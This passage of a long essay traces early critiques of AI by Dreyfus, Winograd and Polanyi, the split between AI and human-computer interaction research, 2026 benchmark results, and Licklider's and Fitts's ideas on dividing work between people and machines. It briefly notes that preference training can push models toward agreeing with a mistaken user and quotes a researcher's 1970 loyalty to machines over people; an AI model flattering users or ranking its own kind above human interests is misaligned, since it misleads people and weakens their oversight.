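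Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote one of the most admired AI programs of the time, which obeyed typed English commands about a simulated table of toy blocks. He later turned against the approach and wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean government minister. The blog post *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017) quotes their complaint that computers built on a mistaken idea of understanding can represent knowledge only as acquiring and manipulating facts. They believed that people interpret everything they hear against a shared, mostly unstated background.

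In a 1991 essay, also in *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer*, Winograd gave the example of a doctor asking a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" Before an examination, the doctor may want to know whether the patient has food in front of her at that moment. If she is in the hospital for anorexia, the doctor is more likely to be asking whether she has eaten some minimum in the past day. After surgery, the question may be whether she has taken any food by mouth. The nurse usually answers the right question without noticing that there was a choice. A rule-based medical program needs a fixed meaning for "eating" or a further rule for choosing among meanings, and the terms in that rule need interpreting too.

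The critics were largely right about programs like CADUCEUS, a diagnostic program that Winograd also described. It had 500 disease profiles and 6,500 rules about symptoms, but after fifteen years of development it was reportedly right in only 75% of carefully selected test cases. The physician behind it believed that adding 50 more diseases would make it workable.

### Learning without explicit rules

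The critics had a weaker case when they moved from what programmers could write down to what any program could do. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. The mathematician Max Newman had made a related point to Polanyi in 1949, at a seminar in Manchester that Turing also attended. According to the notes published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Newman said that logic could not settle the question, which rested on a belief that machines can't do anything radically new, and that people would have to investigate that belief by experiment.

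Chess was the clearest test. In 1965 Dreyfus reported that the program written by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice, and that no program played even good amateur chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Grudin notes that how well it played in the middle of the game surprised Dreyfus. Grudin concludes that Dreyfus forecast chess no better than Newell and Simon, who had expected a computer champion by 1967.

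A defender of Dreyfus could reply that Deep Blue won by calculating an enormous number of positions, which isn't how people play, but this reply doesn't work for AlphaZero, a program that Google's DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in the whole board and proposes a few promising moves, and a search then follows them out. AlphaZero therefore does both jobs in a partnership that Dreyfus had thought would be formidable, in which a human player zeroes in on an interesting part of the game and then calls on a machine to count out the alternatives.

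Programmers train a network to recognize faces by showing it many labeled photographs, without listing the features of each face. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until it gives the right answers. Afterward, the programmers usually can't say exactly how it tells two faces apart. Polanyi's teacher and pupil are in a similar situation. Polanyi may have been right that people know much that they can't state, but a machine can acquire some of the same abilities without anyone stating that knowledge.

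The Dreyfus brothers anticipated this in 1988 and offered a better objection. A network has to generalize from its examples to new cases of the same type, but someone has to decide what counts as the same type. If the designer decides, the network works only where that choice fits. They argued that a network may need human needs, emotions and a body like ours to make this decision itself as people would.

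The networks of 1988 did not resolve this. Since then, language models trained on vast amounts of human writing have learned much of the human sense of what is relevant, without having a body. A current model that has read the patient's notes will usually interpret the doctor's question about eating as the nurse would. The brothers therefore seem to have overestimated what a machine would need, at least for language.

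The critics mostly didn't claim that the gaps would last forever. Dreyfus wrote about three abilities that digital computers lacked, and thought a different kind of machine, more like the brain, might one day have them all. Winograd went further in a 2000 interview (Vendelø, 2002, *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*), saying that he saw no ultimate limit on artificial intelligence. He believed that thinking is a physical process in the brain, though he doubted that it consists of manipulating symbols as a program does.

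When Winograd was a student, people argued heatedly over whether a computer needed full logical understanding to recognize speech. By 2000, programs without such understanding took dictation with up to 90% accuracy. He expected statistics and processing power to overcome more limits in the same way. But he still thought AI as a productive science would have to wait for discoveries in biology, perhaps for decades.

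### The claimed gaps in 2026

Dreyfus took one of his arguments from Descartes, whom he quotes in *What Computers Can't Do* to open a chapter on the role of the body. Descartes held that reason is a universal instrument, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, so it will always fail at something. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this claim. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

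The ARC Prize Foundation introduced a test made up of games in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The difference between the two scores suggests that human engineers were still supplying something useful. But even on the standard setup, AI scores rose from under 1% to about 70% in eight months, which casts doubt on the idea that the test showed a basic difference between people and machines.

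In 2021, Zhou and colleagues judged that humans generally surpass machines in language and in skill with people. Persuasion tests both. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The general claim that machines are worse than people at dealing with people therefore no longer holds, although a machine might persuade well without being good at other interpersonal tasks, such as comforting a grieving friend.

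Bush left mathematicians to choose by intuition which steps to try, Dreyfus thought that harder mathematics needed intuition as well as calculation, and Polanyi held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea. AI results in mathematics bear on these claims. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

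Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with about a quarter of the human results over the previous decade, so the machines were not merely searching for counterexamples, which is closer to brute force. Polanyi could still be right that no one can write down how a good idea arises. If so, machines now produce good ideas that no one can explain either. However, people had posed the problems, so these results are weaker evidence about whether machines can choose which questions are worth asking.

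Physical skill is harder to judge, because the games, the persuasion and the mathematics did not require a body. Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that nobody can learn from a manual alone. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $2 billion on AI in the 1980s, partly to develop a self-driving land vehicle, but did not succeed. In 2005 a few driverless vehicles finished the agency's desert race, and driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several cities. So machines can acquire at least one bodily skill of the kind Polanyi meant. Driving on mapped roads is weak evidence about whether a robot could nurse a patient or repair an old house. For work like that, the claim that machines lack part of human intelligence is probably still much stronger than it is for mathematics.

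Judgment in unfamiliar settings is the other area where the evidence is thin. Winograd quotes the remark that someone who makes a brilliant chess move while the house is burning down isn't showing intelligence. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to work out the goal of each game, but its designers gave every game a goal and made winning the right thing to do. We can't tell from a good score whether a model would notice that the game had stopped mattering. Still, a better machine could close this gap too, and a suitable test could show that it had.

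Some people accept all these results and still say that the machine doesn't really understand. Minsky observed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that computers already did many things no person could do without thinking, but that most people still suspected an illusion. Whether a machine has any awareness as it performs is a serious question, but we can't settle it with test scores. The claim that a machine doesn't understand also gives no reason to expect that adding a person would improve the work.

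### From a gap to a role for people

Because Dreyfus thought that machines lacked three human abilities, he ended his 1965 paper by recommending that people and digital computers cooperate, at least in the short run, with people structuring a problem and machines working out the details. Winograd and Flores thought that designers should build tools that extend what people can do, and should anticipate how those tools would break down. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT argued in 1970 that computers would be dangerous unless they could understand speech, because they needed it to understand context. Grudin replies that computers are not dangerous as long as people who understand the context control them.

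These are sensible ways to design a system around a real gap, but a gap in a machine's abilities doesn't guarantee a job for a person. The machine may get the result in another way, as dictation software did. The people available may lack the missing ability too, since few doctors remember every rare disease. Or they may have it but be unable to use it to improve the machine's work, like an architect who overrules a program in the wrong places. A gap isn't necessary either, because comparative advantage can give people useful work even where the machine is better at everything.

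### Ability and standing

Some reasons for involving people have little to do with ability. They concern standing, meaning whose goals count, who is responsible for a decision and who needs to understand it. The same author often gives both kinds of reason, but they should be separated because a more capable machine would disprove only the claims about ability.

Dreyfus's remarks on goals contain both kinds of claim. He pointed out that people often begin with a vague dissatisfaction and find out what they wanted only when something relieves it. If he meant that a machine can't help someone whose goal is still unclear, this is a claim about ability, and a machine that asked good questions could refute it. In 1962 Engelbart had already imagined a computer questioning its user until it could propose a definition the user wanted. But even if a program could predict a client's taste in houses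 better than the client could, a house would be a good one only if it suited the client.

Not everyone has accepted that human goals come first. In the 2000 interview, Winograd said Minsky valued the progress of intelligence for its own sake, while he gave priority to other human values. Grudin quotes Ross Quillian, another AI researcher, who said in 1970 that if people and intelligent machines ever came into conflict, his loyalty would go to intelligent life in any medium. On that view, a machine would gain standing by becoming more capable. Most people don't judge one another's standing by capability. A patient, for example, may refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows far more about it. A machine with experiences and interests of its own would raise a different question, which a test of its abilities wouldn't settle.

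Winograd's main worry about responsibility came from comparing expert systems to a bureaucracy. The person who writes a rule can't foresee every case in which others will apply it, and the person who applies it doesn't know how the system reached its answer. Both can truthfully say they followed the procedure. "The result belongs to no one," Winograd wrote. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes, but somebody would still have to answer for those it made. Responsibility is harder to assign with learned systems, because nobody wrote their rules.

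Someone who signs off on a machine's work can take full responsibility for it only if they can check it, and fewer people can do so as the work gets harder. As machines improve, one can still hold that a person or an organization should answer for the result, but it becomes less safe to assume that the person who signs has really made the decision.

A machine also can't understand something on a person's behalf. It may explain a treatment better than any doctor, but the patient's consent means little unless the patient understands the risks. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners declared that solving famous problems is only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is to understand. More capable machines may make such a goal easier or harder to reach, but their existence wouldn't make it mistaken. Still, people don't need to understand everything they rely on, and most patients take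 antibiotics without knowing how they work. Anyone who claims that a particular person must understand a particular decision therefore needs to explain why.

A person's standing to make a decision doesn't show that involving them makes the result more accurate. If a less capable person has the right to overrule a more capable machine, some decisions will be worse. Most people think a patient's right to refuse treatment is worth having despite the same drawback, but a right to approve routine calculations may not be.

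## Why AI and human-computer interaction became separate fields

For decades, few researchers published in both AI and human-computer interaction (HCI), which puzzled Grudin. The two fields had good reason to work closely together. Both count Allen Newell and Herbert Simon among their founders, and designing a machine that people can question and overrule requires knowing how the machine reaches its answers, which AI researchers study, and how people behave when they use it, which HCI researchers study.

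His 2009 explanation is a social history that deals more with money, equipment and careers than with ideas. He uses "HCI" mainly to mean the community that formed around the Special Interest Group on Computer-Human Interaction (SIGCHI), part of the computing society ACM, and its annual conference, CHI.

### Goals, money, machines and users

AI researchers set out to build a rival to human intelligence, while CHI researchers tried to improve applications that were about to reach a mass market. People could have pursued both goals if they had expected AI to take a long time. In 1970, however, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and one with genius-level intelligence a few months later. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but other leading researchers in the article expected such a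 machine by 1985. Anyone who believed this had little reason to work on command names, screen layouts and text editors, because the machine would soon take care of them.

Similarly, in the 1980s AI researchers and journalists regularly announced that people would soon control computers mainly by speaking or typing ordinary language. If they were right, research on other ways of controlling a computer was largely pointless. At MCC, an American research consortium where Grudin worked, some HCI proposals failed because they didn't promise a tenfold increase in productivity.

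Licklider drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of forecast. In 1960 he cited an Air Force estimate that intelligent machines were perhaps 20 years away. He thought this left about five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". By his reasoning, work on interaction would be useful until intelligent machines arrived, so even an optimist about AI could support it. Most of the researchers he later funded were much more confident than he was that those machines would arrive soon.

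The time researchers had to produce results depended on who funded them. Governments, the main sponsors of AI research and the main customers of companies that sold AI products, could take a long view until they lost patience. Winograd told Vendelø in an interview that the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford ran on large umbrella grants, so researchers could follow their interests without justifying each project. CHI took much of its inspiration from companies that sold products to the public and wanted a return soon.

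The cost of hardware also separated the fields. AI programs needed mainframes and later expensive workstations, whereas CHI researchers cared about machines that ordinary people might buy. CHI researchers therefore took up graphical interfaces only after Apple's Macintosh succeeded in 1985, though Ivan Sutherland and Engelbart had built them on expensive computers in the 1960s.

Researchers in the two fields also designed for different users, so they needed different methods. People rarely chose the AI products of the 1980s for themselves. A soldier, for example, used a speech system because the army had bought it. Researchers who studied such systems usually trained their subjects first, then ran controlled experiments and used statistics to detect small effects. Small effects matter when trained staff repeat a task all day, because each second saved adds up. CHI researchers designed for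 people who were free to give up on a product, such as someone trying a word processor at home. They watched a small group use a product for the first time and looked for large problems, such as not being able to find the print command, which matter more to a new user than saving a second.

Experiments with trained operators belonged to human factors and ergonomics, an older field that studied how people used equipment at work. Human factors specialists did much of the government-funded research on the usability of AI, so CHI researchers had little contact with AI even when AI researchers wanted to know about users. Engelbart's program doesn't fit either pattern well, because he wanted people to adopt his system by choice, as in CHI research, but expected them to train for it.

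Grudin thinks these differences made the two fields compete directly for money, students and attention. If he is right, HCI should have done well when AI did badly, and vice versa.

### Winters and booms

By 1960 the first reasoning and translation programs had disappointed people. Managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for two large government-funded computers and gave Sutherland, then a graduate student, time on them. He wrote Sketchpad, a drawing program with the first graphical user interface. In Grudin's history, Sketchpad is the clearest case of HCI using resources that AI had left idle.

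The short lull ended in 1962, when Licklider became director of the Information Processing Techniques Office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and AI began to receive extraordinary support. In 2009 dollars, funding for MIT's Project MAC, which included Minsky's work, started at $14 million for 1963 and passed $20 million a year by the end of the decade. The money made AI researchers financially independent within their departments. HCI had trouble attracting students and funds, though some researchers began to study the psychology of programming, since programmers were the main people who used computers directly.

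In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote such a discouraging report on AI research for the British government that British funding almost disappeared. ARPA also cut its AI funding sharply and ended its large speech-understanding program in 1975. Over the next decade, companies and universities set up influential HCI laboratories, including those at Xerox PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and the University of California, San Diego. SIGCHI formed in 1982 and held its first conference in 1983.

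By then AI was recovering. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, and other governments feared falling behind. The US Congress relaxed antitrust law so that companies could found MCC, and the Pentagon's new Strategic Computing Initiative was spending $400 million a year by 1988. European and British programs together spent over $200 million a year on AI. In 1985 alone, 150 American companies invested an estimated $2 billion in the field. An HCI journal, the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, published so much on AI that in 1989 it spun off a second journal for knowledge acquisition, which it reabsorbed in 1996.

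The AI boom ended because the products did not work well enough, and interest fell quickly. Attendance at AAAI, the main American AI conference, dropped from between 4,000 and 5,000 each year from 1986 to 1988 to fewer than 3,000 in 1990 and fewer than 2,000 in 1991. By 2009 it was slightly under 1,000. Meanwhile, many computer science departments hired HCI professors and made the subject part of their core curriculum.

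The dates fit the idea of a contest only roughly. Grudin says that the Soviet Sputnik satellite revived research funding after the first lull, but Sputnik went up in 1957, before the lull began. SIGCHI held its first conference during an AI boom. The Macintosh succeeded during the same boom, and its success brought computer scientists to CHI in large numbers. MCC also hired many HCI researchers with money that companies had raised to compete with Japan in AI. In the AI winter that followed, some money for human interaction went to AI research. A manager at the US National Science Foundation told Grudin that he was proudest of having doubled the already large budget for natural language research, which was part of a program for human interaction.

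Cheap personal computers could explain much of why HCI grew when AI declined, even if the two fields had never competed. They gave HCI researchers many new users to study. They also ruined the makers of LISP machines, special computers for AI programs, because the same programs soon ran well enough on a Macintosh. Researchers in the two fields did compete for some grants and students, but three downturns are too few to show how much of HCI's growth came from AI's decline.

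### Two laboratories with the same sponsor

In *Two computer scientists, two visions*, the journalist John Markoff (2024) writes that modern computing took shape in the 1960s in two laboratories on either side of Stanford University. McCarthy founded the Stanford AI Laboratory to build a thinking machine within about a decade. Engelbart's laboratory was building a system to extend what people could do with their minds.

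Markoff said in a 2016 Robohub interview, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, that the two laboratories gave rise to separate research communities that "don't really speak to each other". He also traced some of the division to the name McCarthy chose for his field. McCarthy wanted to distance himself from cybernetics and disliked its founder, Norbert Wiener, who had warned labor leaders that automation would take jobs from their members.

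Licklider's office at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded McCarthy's and Engelbart's laboratories at the same time, so a shortage of money for one camp can't explain why the two groups had so little to do with each other. Sketchpad, the subject of Sutherland's thesis, also had connections to AI. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy and Minsky, supervised the thesis, and Sutherland later succeeded Licklider as head of the ARPA office. In the 1960s the people who funded and supervised computing research didn't treat AI and interaction as rival causes, even if many researchers did.

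Markoff's contrast describes the founders better than the researchers who came after them. In the same Robohub interview, he guessed that about half of AI researchers felt strongly that AI should keep people involved. He named three AI researchers who regard Engelbart as their hero: Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber, who helped create Apple's Siri, and Eric Horvitz, a former president of AAAI. Markoff also qualifies the contrast by noting that a tool that extends people's abilities may leave fewer of them employed.

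Two groups at the same university may ignore each other for reasons that have little to do with their views on people and machines. Winograd told Vendelø that at MIT, when he mentioned at a party that he worked in the AI laboratory, students of the linguist Noam Chomsky would walk away. Minsky and Chomsky were openly hostile to each other, although both groups studied language. At Stanford, McCarthy's students kept apart from those of Edward Feigenbaum, who built expert systems, though both groups worked in AI. If groups within one field separate this easily, the distance between AI and HCI is less surprising.

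### Winograd's move and the divide inside both fields

Winograd moved from AI to HCI. He told Vendelø that he wrote his program about toy blocks at MIT both to understand how human language works and to make computers easier to use. He later realized that a computer can be easy to use without understanding ordinary language, and that getting people and computers to work well together involved many other problems.

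For about five years after he left AI, Winograd had no name for what he did. He was writing philosophy with Flores, though he wasn't a philosopher, and computer science graduate students couldn't build careers on philosophy. HCI gave them something concrete to design. He came to think he had been doing HCI all along, and he still found much of what he had learned in AI useful, because an analysis of how people think can help in designing programs that suit people as well as programs that imitate them.

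Winograd's career supports Grudin's emphasis on institutions, because he chose his new field partly based on what a department could teach. It also shows that a researcher could take a lot of knowledge from one field to the other. SIGCHI gave him its award for lifetime research in 2011, according to Stanford University's *Terry Winograd*.

Winograd (2006), in *Shifting viewpoints*, argued that beneath the familiar opposition between AI and HCI is a deeper one, between a rationalistic and a design approach, that exists within both fields. *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* (2011), a blog post about the essay, explains that the rationalistic approach models people as cognitive machines, while the design approach concentrates on how a person interacts with everything around them. Winograd had long seen this as "a battle between two competing philosophies" about the most effective way to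 use computers.

HCI has always had a rationalistic side. One of its best-known early methods is the keystroke-level model, which Newell developed with Stuart Card and Thomas Moran. The analyst breaks a task into small actions, gives each a standard time and adds them up. For example, the model predicts that someone will take just over three seconds to move a hand to the mouse (0.4 seconds), decide what to do (1.35), point at a menu (1.1) and click (0.2).

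Designers can use the sum to compare two menus before building either. But it assumes a practiced user who knows what to do and makes no mistakes. A researcher who takes the design approach would want to know why people in a particular office never open the menu, and would probably have to go there and watch.

Some AI researchers built programs that took account of the person using them. Gerhard Fischer presented a "critic" at an AI conference in 1987, a program that inspects a programmer's code and suggests improvements. The programmer still writes the code and can ignore the advice. Fischer published in both AI and human-computer interaction for decades.

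If Winograd is right, researchers would still disagree about how much they can accomplish with a formal model of the user even if AI and HCI merged. His contrast can't explain why the fields separated, because the disagreement exists within both of them. Explaining the separation still requires the differences in goals, money and equipment.

### How each field saw the other

In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities* (2009), Henry Lieberman doubts that rationality and design are opposed. Lieberman, who worked on AI at the MIT Media Lab and published in both fields, blames their separation on two mistaken impressions: HCI researchers thought AI was unreliable, and AI researchers thought interfaces were merely cosmetic.

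Both groups had reasons for their opinions. AI researchers who cared most about the details of a learning algorithm often rushed the interface at the end. The system then did badly in user tests, and both the users and the research funders concluded that the AI was no good. HCI researchers had heard too many claims that a program could understand unrestricted language, followed by assurances that it needed just a little more work.

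Lieberman accuses HCI researchers of a double standard. The first commercial systems with windows, such as the Xerox Star and early versions of Microsoft Windows, also failed to win many users, but their developers improved the design instead of deciding that windows were a bad idea. He says the developers of several AI projects did the same. When programs that tried to predict what users wanted confused them at first, the developers added explanations, improved the feedback and made more realistic promises, and the programs became much easier to use.

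AI's reputation also suffered because people stopped calling a technique AI once it worked. In the 1960s and 1970s ARPA spent millions of dollars on programs that could read printed text. By 2009 such a program came free with a $100 scanner, and people considered it part of the scanner. People also stopped calling search engines and spam filters AI. An HCI researcher who counted only what people still called AI would have seen mostly unsolved problems and failures.

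Standard HCI methods made the comparison still harder for AI. A program that learns from its user may be worse than an ordinary one on the first day and better after a month. Engelbart's system would have had the same trouble in a one-hour test. Lieberman reasonably recommends following users for longer, but this takes more time and money, and a company that wants to ship a product may not agree to it.

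Mistaken impressions probably kept the fields apart longer than necessary, but this doesn't explain why so few people corrected them. If AI and HCI researchers had shared conferences, students and equipment, AI researchers would have watched users struggle with their programs, and HCI researchers would have noticed sooner that speech recognition was improving.

### Researchers who worked in both fields

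Some people did share conferences and equipment. In 1977 a group that included Winograd and the psychologist Donald Norman published a study in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* of a program that held conversations in English. They identified problems that users would have with it. Norman later became a leading figure in HCI and led universities' participation in the early CHI conferences.

In the 1990s, researchers at MIT, Michigan and Minnesota developed recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from other people's choices. They published in both AI and HCI. Most of the differences that had kept the fields apart didn't apply to these systems. The programs ran on ordinary computers, companies could sell them soon, and users were free to ignore the suggestions. So this case supports Grudin's explanation, though he also lists it as evidence that people could overcome the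 divisions.

Sharing a conference did not always bring the two fields together. The Intelligent User Interfaces conference, which ACM's AI and HCI groups co-sponsor, drew many human factors specialists when it first met in 1993. After it resumed in 1997, it attracted more people from AI but few from CHI.

Grudin acknowledges that his account leaves out much of HCI. Researchers in human factors, management information systems and information science also studied people's use of computers, and human factors specialists spent years testing speech systems and expert systems for governments. He focused on CHI because its members often worked in the same computer science departments as AI researchers, which made the lack of contact more striking. His evidence therefore shows that AI was separate from CHI, but not that AI researchers worked without help from people who studied users.

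### What has changed since 2009

In 2009 Grudin expected the fields to come together because computing had become cheap. Machine learning could run on an ordinary PC or through a web browser, so he thought CHI researchers would treat it like any other technology coming into wide use. He was right about this, and it would probably have happened eventually even with modest progress in AI.

His view of AI is out of date. He wrote that AI researchers had scaled down their ambitions, that machines could not do what people do, and that speech technology was far from understanding context as well as a person. He also cited an AAAI study from that year, in which almost everyone agreed that machines far more intelligent than people would not arrive soon. Since then, AI has caught up with people at much mental work, and language models can usually follow the context of a long spoken conversation. The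 leading AI companies openly aim to build machines with general intelligence. The forecasts of 1970 were wrong about the date, but the things machines still fail to do are no longer grounds for dismissing the goal.

Most of the forces in his account have also changed. Companies now pay for the most advanced AI research and sell the results to the public. Hundreds of millions of people with no training have chosen to use a chatbot. Using AI is cheap, but creating a leading model costs more than a university can afford, so expensive hardware again limits who can do the research.

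AI and HCI have almost swapped time horizons. AI companies replace their models every few months, so an HCI researcher who runs a careful study may be describing an old model by the time the results appear. *Insights into the Papers Track Post-PC Meeting Outcomes* (Mayer and Freeman, 2026) describes CHI's selection process, in which researchers revise their papers after a round of reviews and then wait for a second decision, which for the 2026 conference came in January. Findings about how people behave may still hold for newer models, but someone has to test whether they do.

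AI and HCI still have different goals, and the old argument against HCI has returned. Someone who expects machines to do most mental work within a few years may again see little point in designing tools to help people do it. This forecast deserves to be taken more seriously than it did in 1970. Licklider's reply still applies to the years before it comes true. People who want to direct a machine, or understand what it has done, will also need some way to do so, however capable the machine becomes.

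CHI has also grown during this AI boom, which we would not expect if the two fields were simply competing. CHI 2026's *Papers Chairs' Welcome* (2026) reports 4,046 paper submissions in 2024, 5,014 in 2025 and 6,730 in 2026, an increase of two-thirds in two years. Some of the growth may come from AI tools that make papers quicker to write, and submission counts are weak evidence about funding. But HCI is clearly not languishing as it did in the 1960s. The simplest explanation is that the boom gave HCI researchers more to study.

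### Whether the fields have merged

Universities and conferences have created places where the two groups can meet. Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and lists Winograd, who left AI decades earlier, among the affiliated faculty. HCI researchers held a workshop on bridging the gap at CHI in 2019, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted one on human-centered AI in 2022. To find out whether the two groups affect each other's work, though, one has to look at what they publish.

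In *A 20-Year Analysis of the Intersection of HCI and AI Research*, Feng, Li and colleagues compared about 14,000 papers from CHI and NeurIPS between 2001 and 2021. They used a language model to turn each paper's text into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects would have similar lists, and then measured how close the lists were. CHI papers became more like NeurIPS papers over time. But there was almost no trend when they compared each year's CHI papers with 20 years of NeurIPS papers.

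Feng and colleagues conclude that AI influences HCI more than HCI influences AI. The direction is plausible, but similar abstracts don't prove influence, because researchers in both fields may have started writing about the same new technology. NeurIPS also focused mainly on neural networks and statistical learning for much of this period, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rule-based AI that CHI researchers avoided in the 1980s. Feng and colleagues note that they compared only abstracts and didn't look at which papers cited which.

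According to *The Evolution of IJHCS and CHI* (2019), CHI authors mainly cite papers from CHI itself and from two other HCI conferences, UIST and CSCW. For *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, Chen (2023) collected citations of papers that appeared at the same three conferences from 2010 to 2020, and found that a growing share came from within HCI. This happened while CHI papers were coming to resemble AI papers more closely. HCI's growth could explain some of the increase, since a larger field has more authors to cite one another. Still, if the fields had been merging, one would expect the share from outside HCI to rise.

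All three sets of figures come from before the boom in language models. From 2020 to 2024, CHI published 153 papers that used or studied large language models, about 4 percent of the roughly 4,000 papers it accepted. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so the share in 2024 alone was probably much higher. The published results for 2026 don't include this share, because Mayer and Freeman break the papers down by subcommittee and not by whether they concern language models.

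The subcommittee figures give a rough idea of what CHI researchers do. Three subcommittees on understanding people accepted 355 of the conference's 1,705 papers, about a fifth. The subcommittee on computational interaction accepted 53, about 3 percent of the total, and had the lowest acceptance rate of the eighteen. The share of papers that involve building AI systems may be higher than 3 percent, since an author who builds one for patients or students may submit the paper to the subcommittee on health or learning.

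Most of the 153 papers on language models either reported observations and experiments or presented something the researchers had built. HCI researchers study other people's systems, but they also make their own writing tools, tutors and programming aids. They usually build these on a model that an AI company has already trained, and they often can't see how the company trained it.

This matters because companies now make some decisions about interaction when they train a model. Training affects how readily the model requests clarification, expresses uncertainty, or agrees with a mistaken user. An application designer can give the model instructions about this, but can't be sure it will follow them. During training, companies commonly ask people to compare two answers, then adjust the model toward the kind those people prefer. This is a form of user testing, but a rater's choice of the more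 pleasing answer doesn't show whether either would help someone do better work over a month.

CHI researchers have often taken up a technology after it was already succeeding, as they did with graphical interfaces in 1985. People who cared about interaction, including Engelbart and the researchers at Xerox PARC, had already made many of the important design decisions for those interfaces. With language models, AI researchers made most of the important design decisions before many HCI researchers became involved. The fields now share a subject and many tools, but HCI still depends on AI much more than the reverse. HCI researchers at AI companies may have more influence than publications show, since companies don't publish everything they learn from users.

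## Dividing tasks and control between a person and a machine

When a person and a machine work on the same job, a designer has to decide which of them does each part and which can start, stop or overrule a step. Companies that train AI models now make many of these decisions, but psychologists were already arguing about them in the 1950s, when the machines were mostly autopilots and radar equipment.

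### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider wanted to know how scientists spend their working time but could find no detailed record, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he kept track of his own. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw what they meant as soon as they were finished. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he spent several hours making the results comparable, then a few seconds learning what he wanted to know.

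Licklider also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they involved. He knew that his observations of himself were a poor sample, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that much intellectual work consists of searching, calculating and plotting, which machines could do faster.

In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations the computer had no routine for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It would also suggest courses of action and recognize patterns where it could, but with a "clearly secondary status." Licklider didn't expect the boundary to stay sharp. Nobody could say whose decision it was if a person and a computer both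 recalled the same precedent and favored the same action.

The computers of 1960 could solve only problems that someone had already fully formulated. Licklider wanted computers to help while a person was still working out what the question was, and to do so fast enough to be useful. To illustrate the delay, he imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives twenty feet of printed numbers next week, after the battle is over.

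Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes partners such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. He did not apply it to systems that designers had meant to automate completely, but where operators still did the tasks that could not feasibly be automated. He thought symbiosis would probably be an interim stage, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

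Licklider hoped to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague whose abilities supplement one's own. Engelbart's imaginary clerk resembles such a colleague, but Engelbart wanted to redesign the whole system around it, including the person's concepts, methods and training. Licklider's prerequisites were all improvements to computers, such as shared machines, larger memories, better programming languages and better displays. A computer that could plot a graph in a second would save Licklider the hours he spent plotting. Engelbart would have wanted a research group to work out what scientists should do differently once graphs took almost no time, and then to teach them. The two ideas overlap, since a scientist who no longer avoids problems that require a lot of plotting has already begun to work differently.

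### The Fitts list

Specialists in human factors call the decision about who does what function allocation. Their best-known guide to it comes from a 1951 research plan for American air traffic control, written by ten psychologists under the editorship of Paul Fitts. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with the machines of the time in eleven respects:

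| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
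| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Some entries rested on measurements. For example, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin leveling the aircraft, much longer than an autopilot would have taken. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

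Fitts and his colleagues thought the division of tasks should depend on more than whether a person or a machine does each function better, which is the only criterion if the list is read literally. They warned that cost, training and the maintenance of skills also matter, and that nobody could foresee what machines would do in the future. They thought people needed active and interesting work to stay alert. They also thought machines should monitor people, rather than the usual reverse, because people monitor badly. For example, they wanted equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

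### What a list of strengths leaves out

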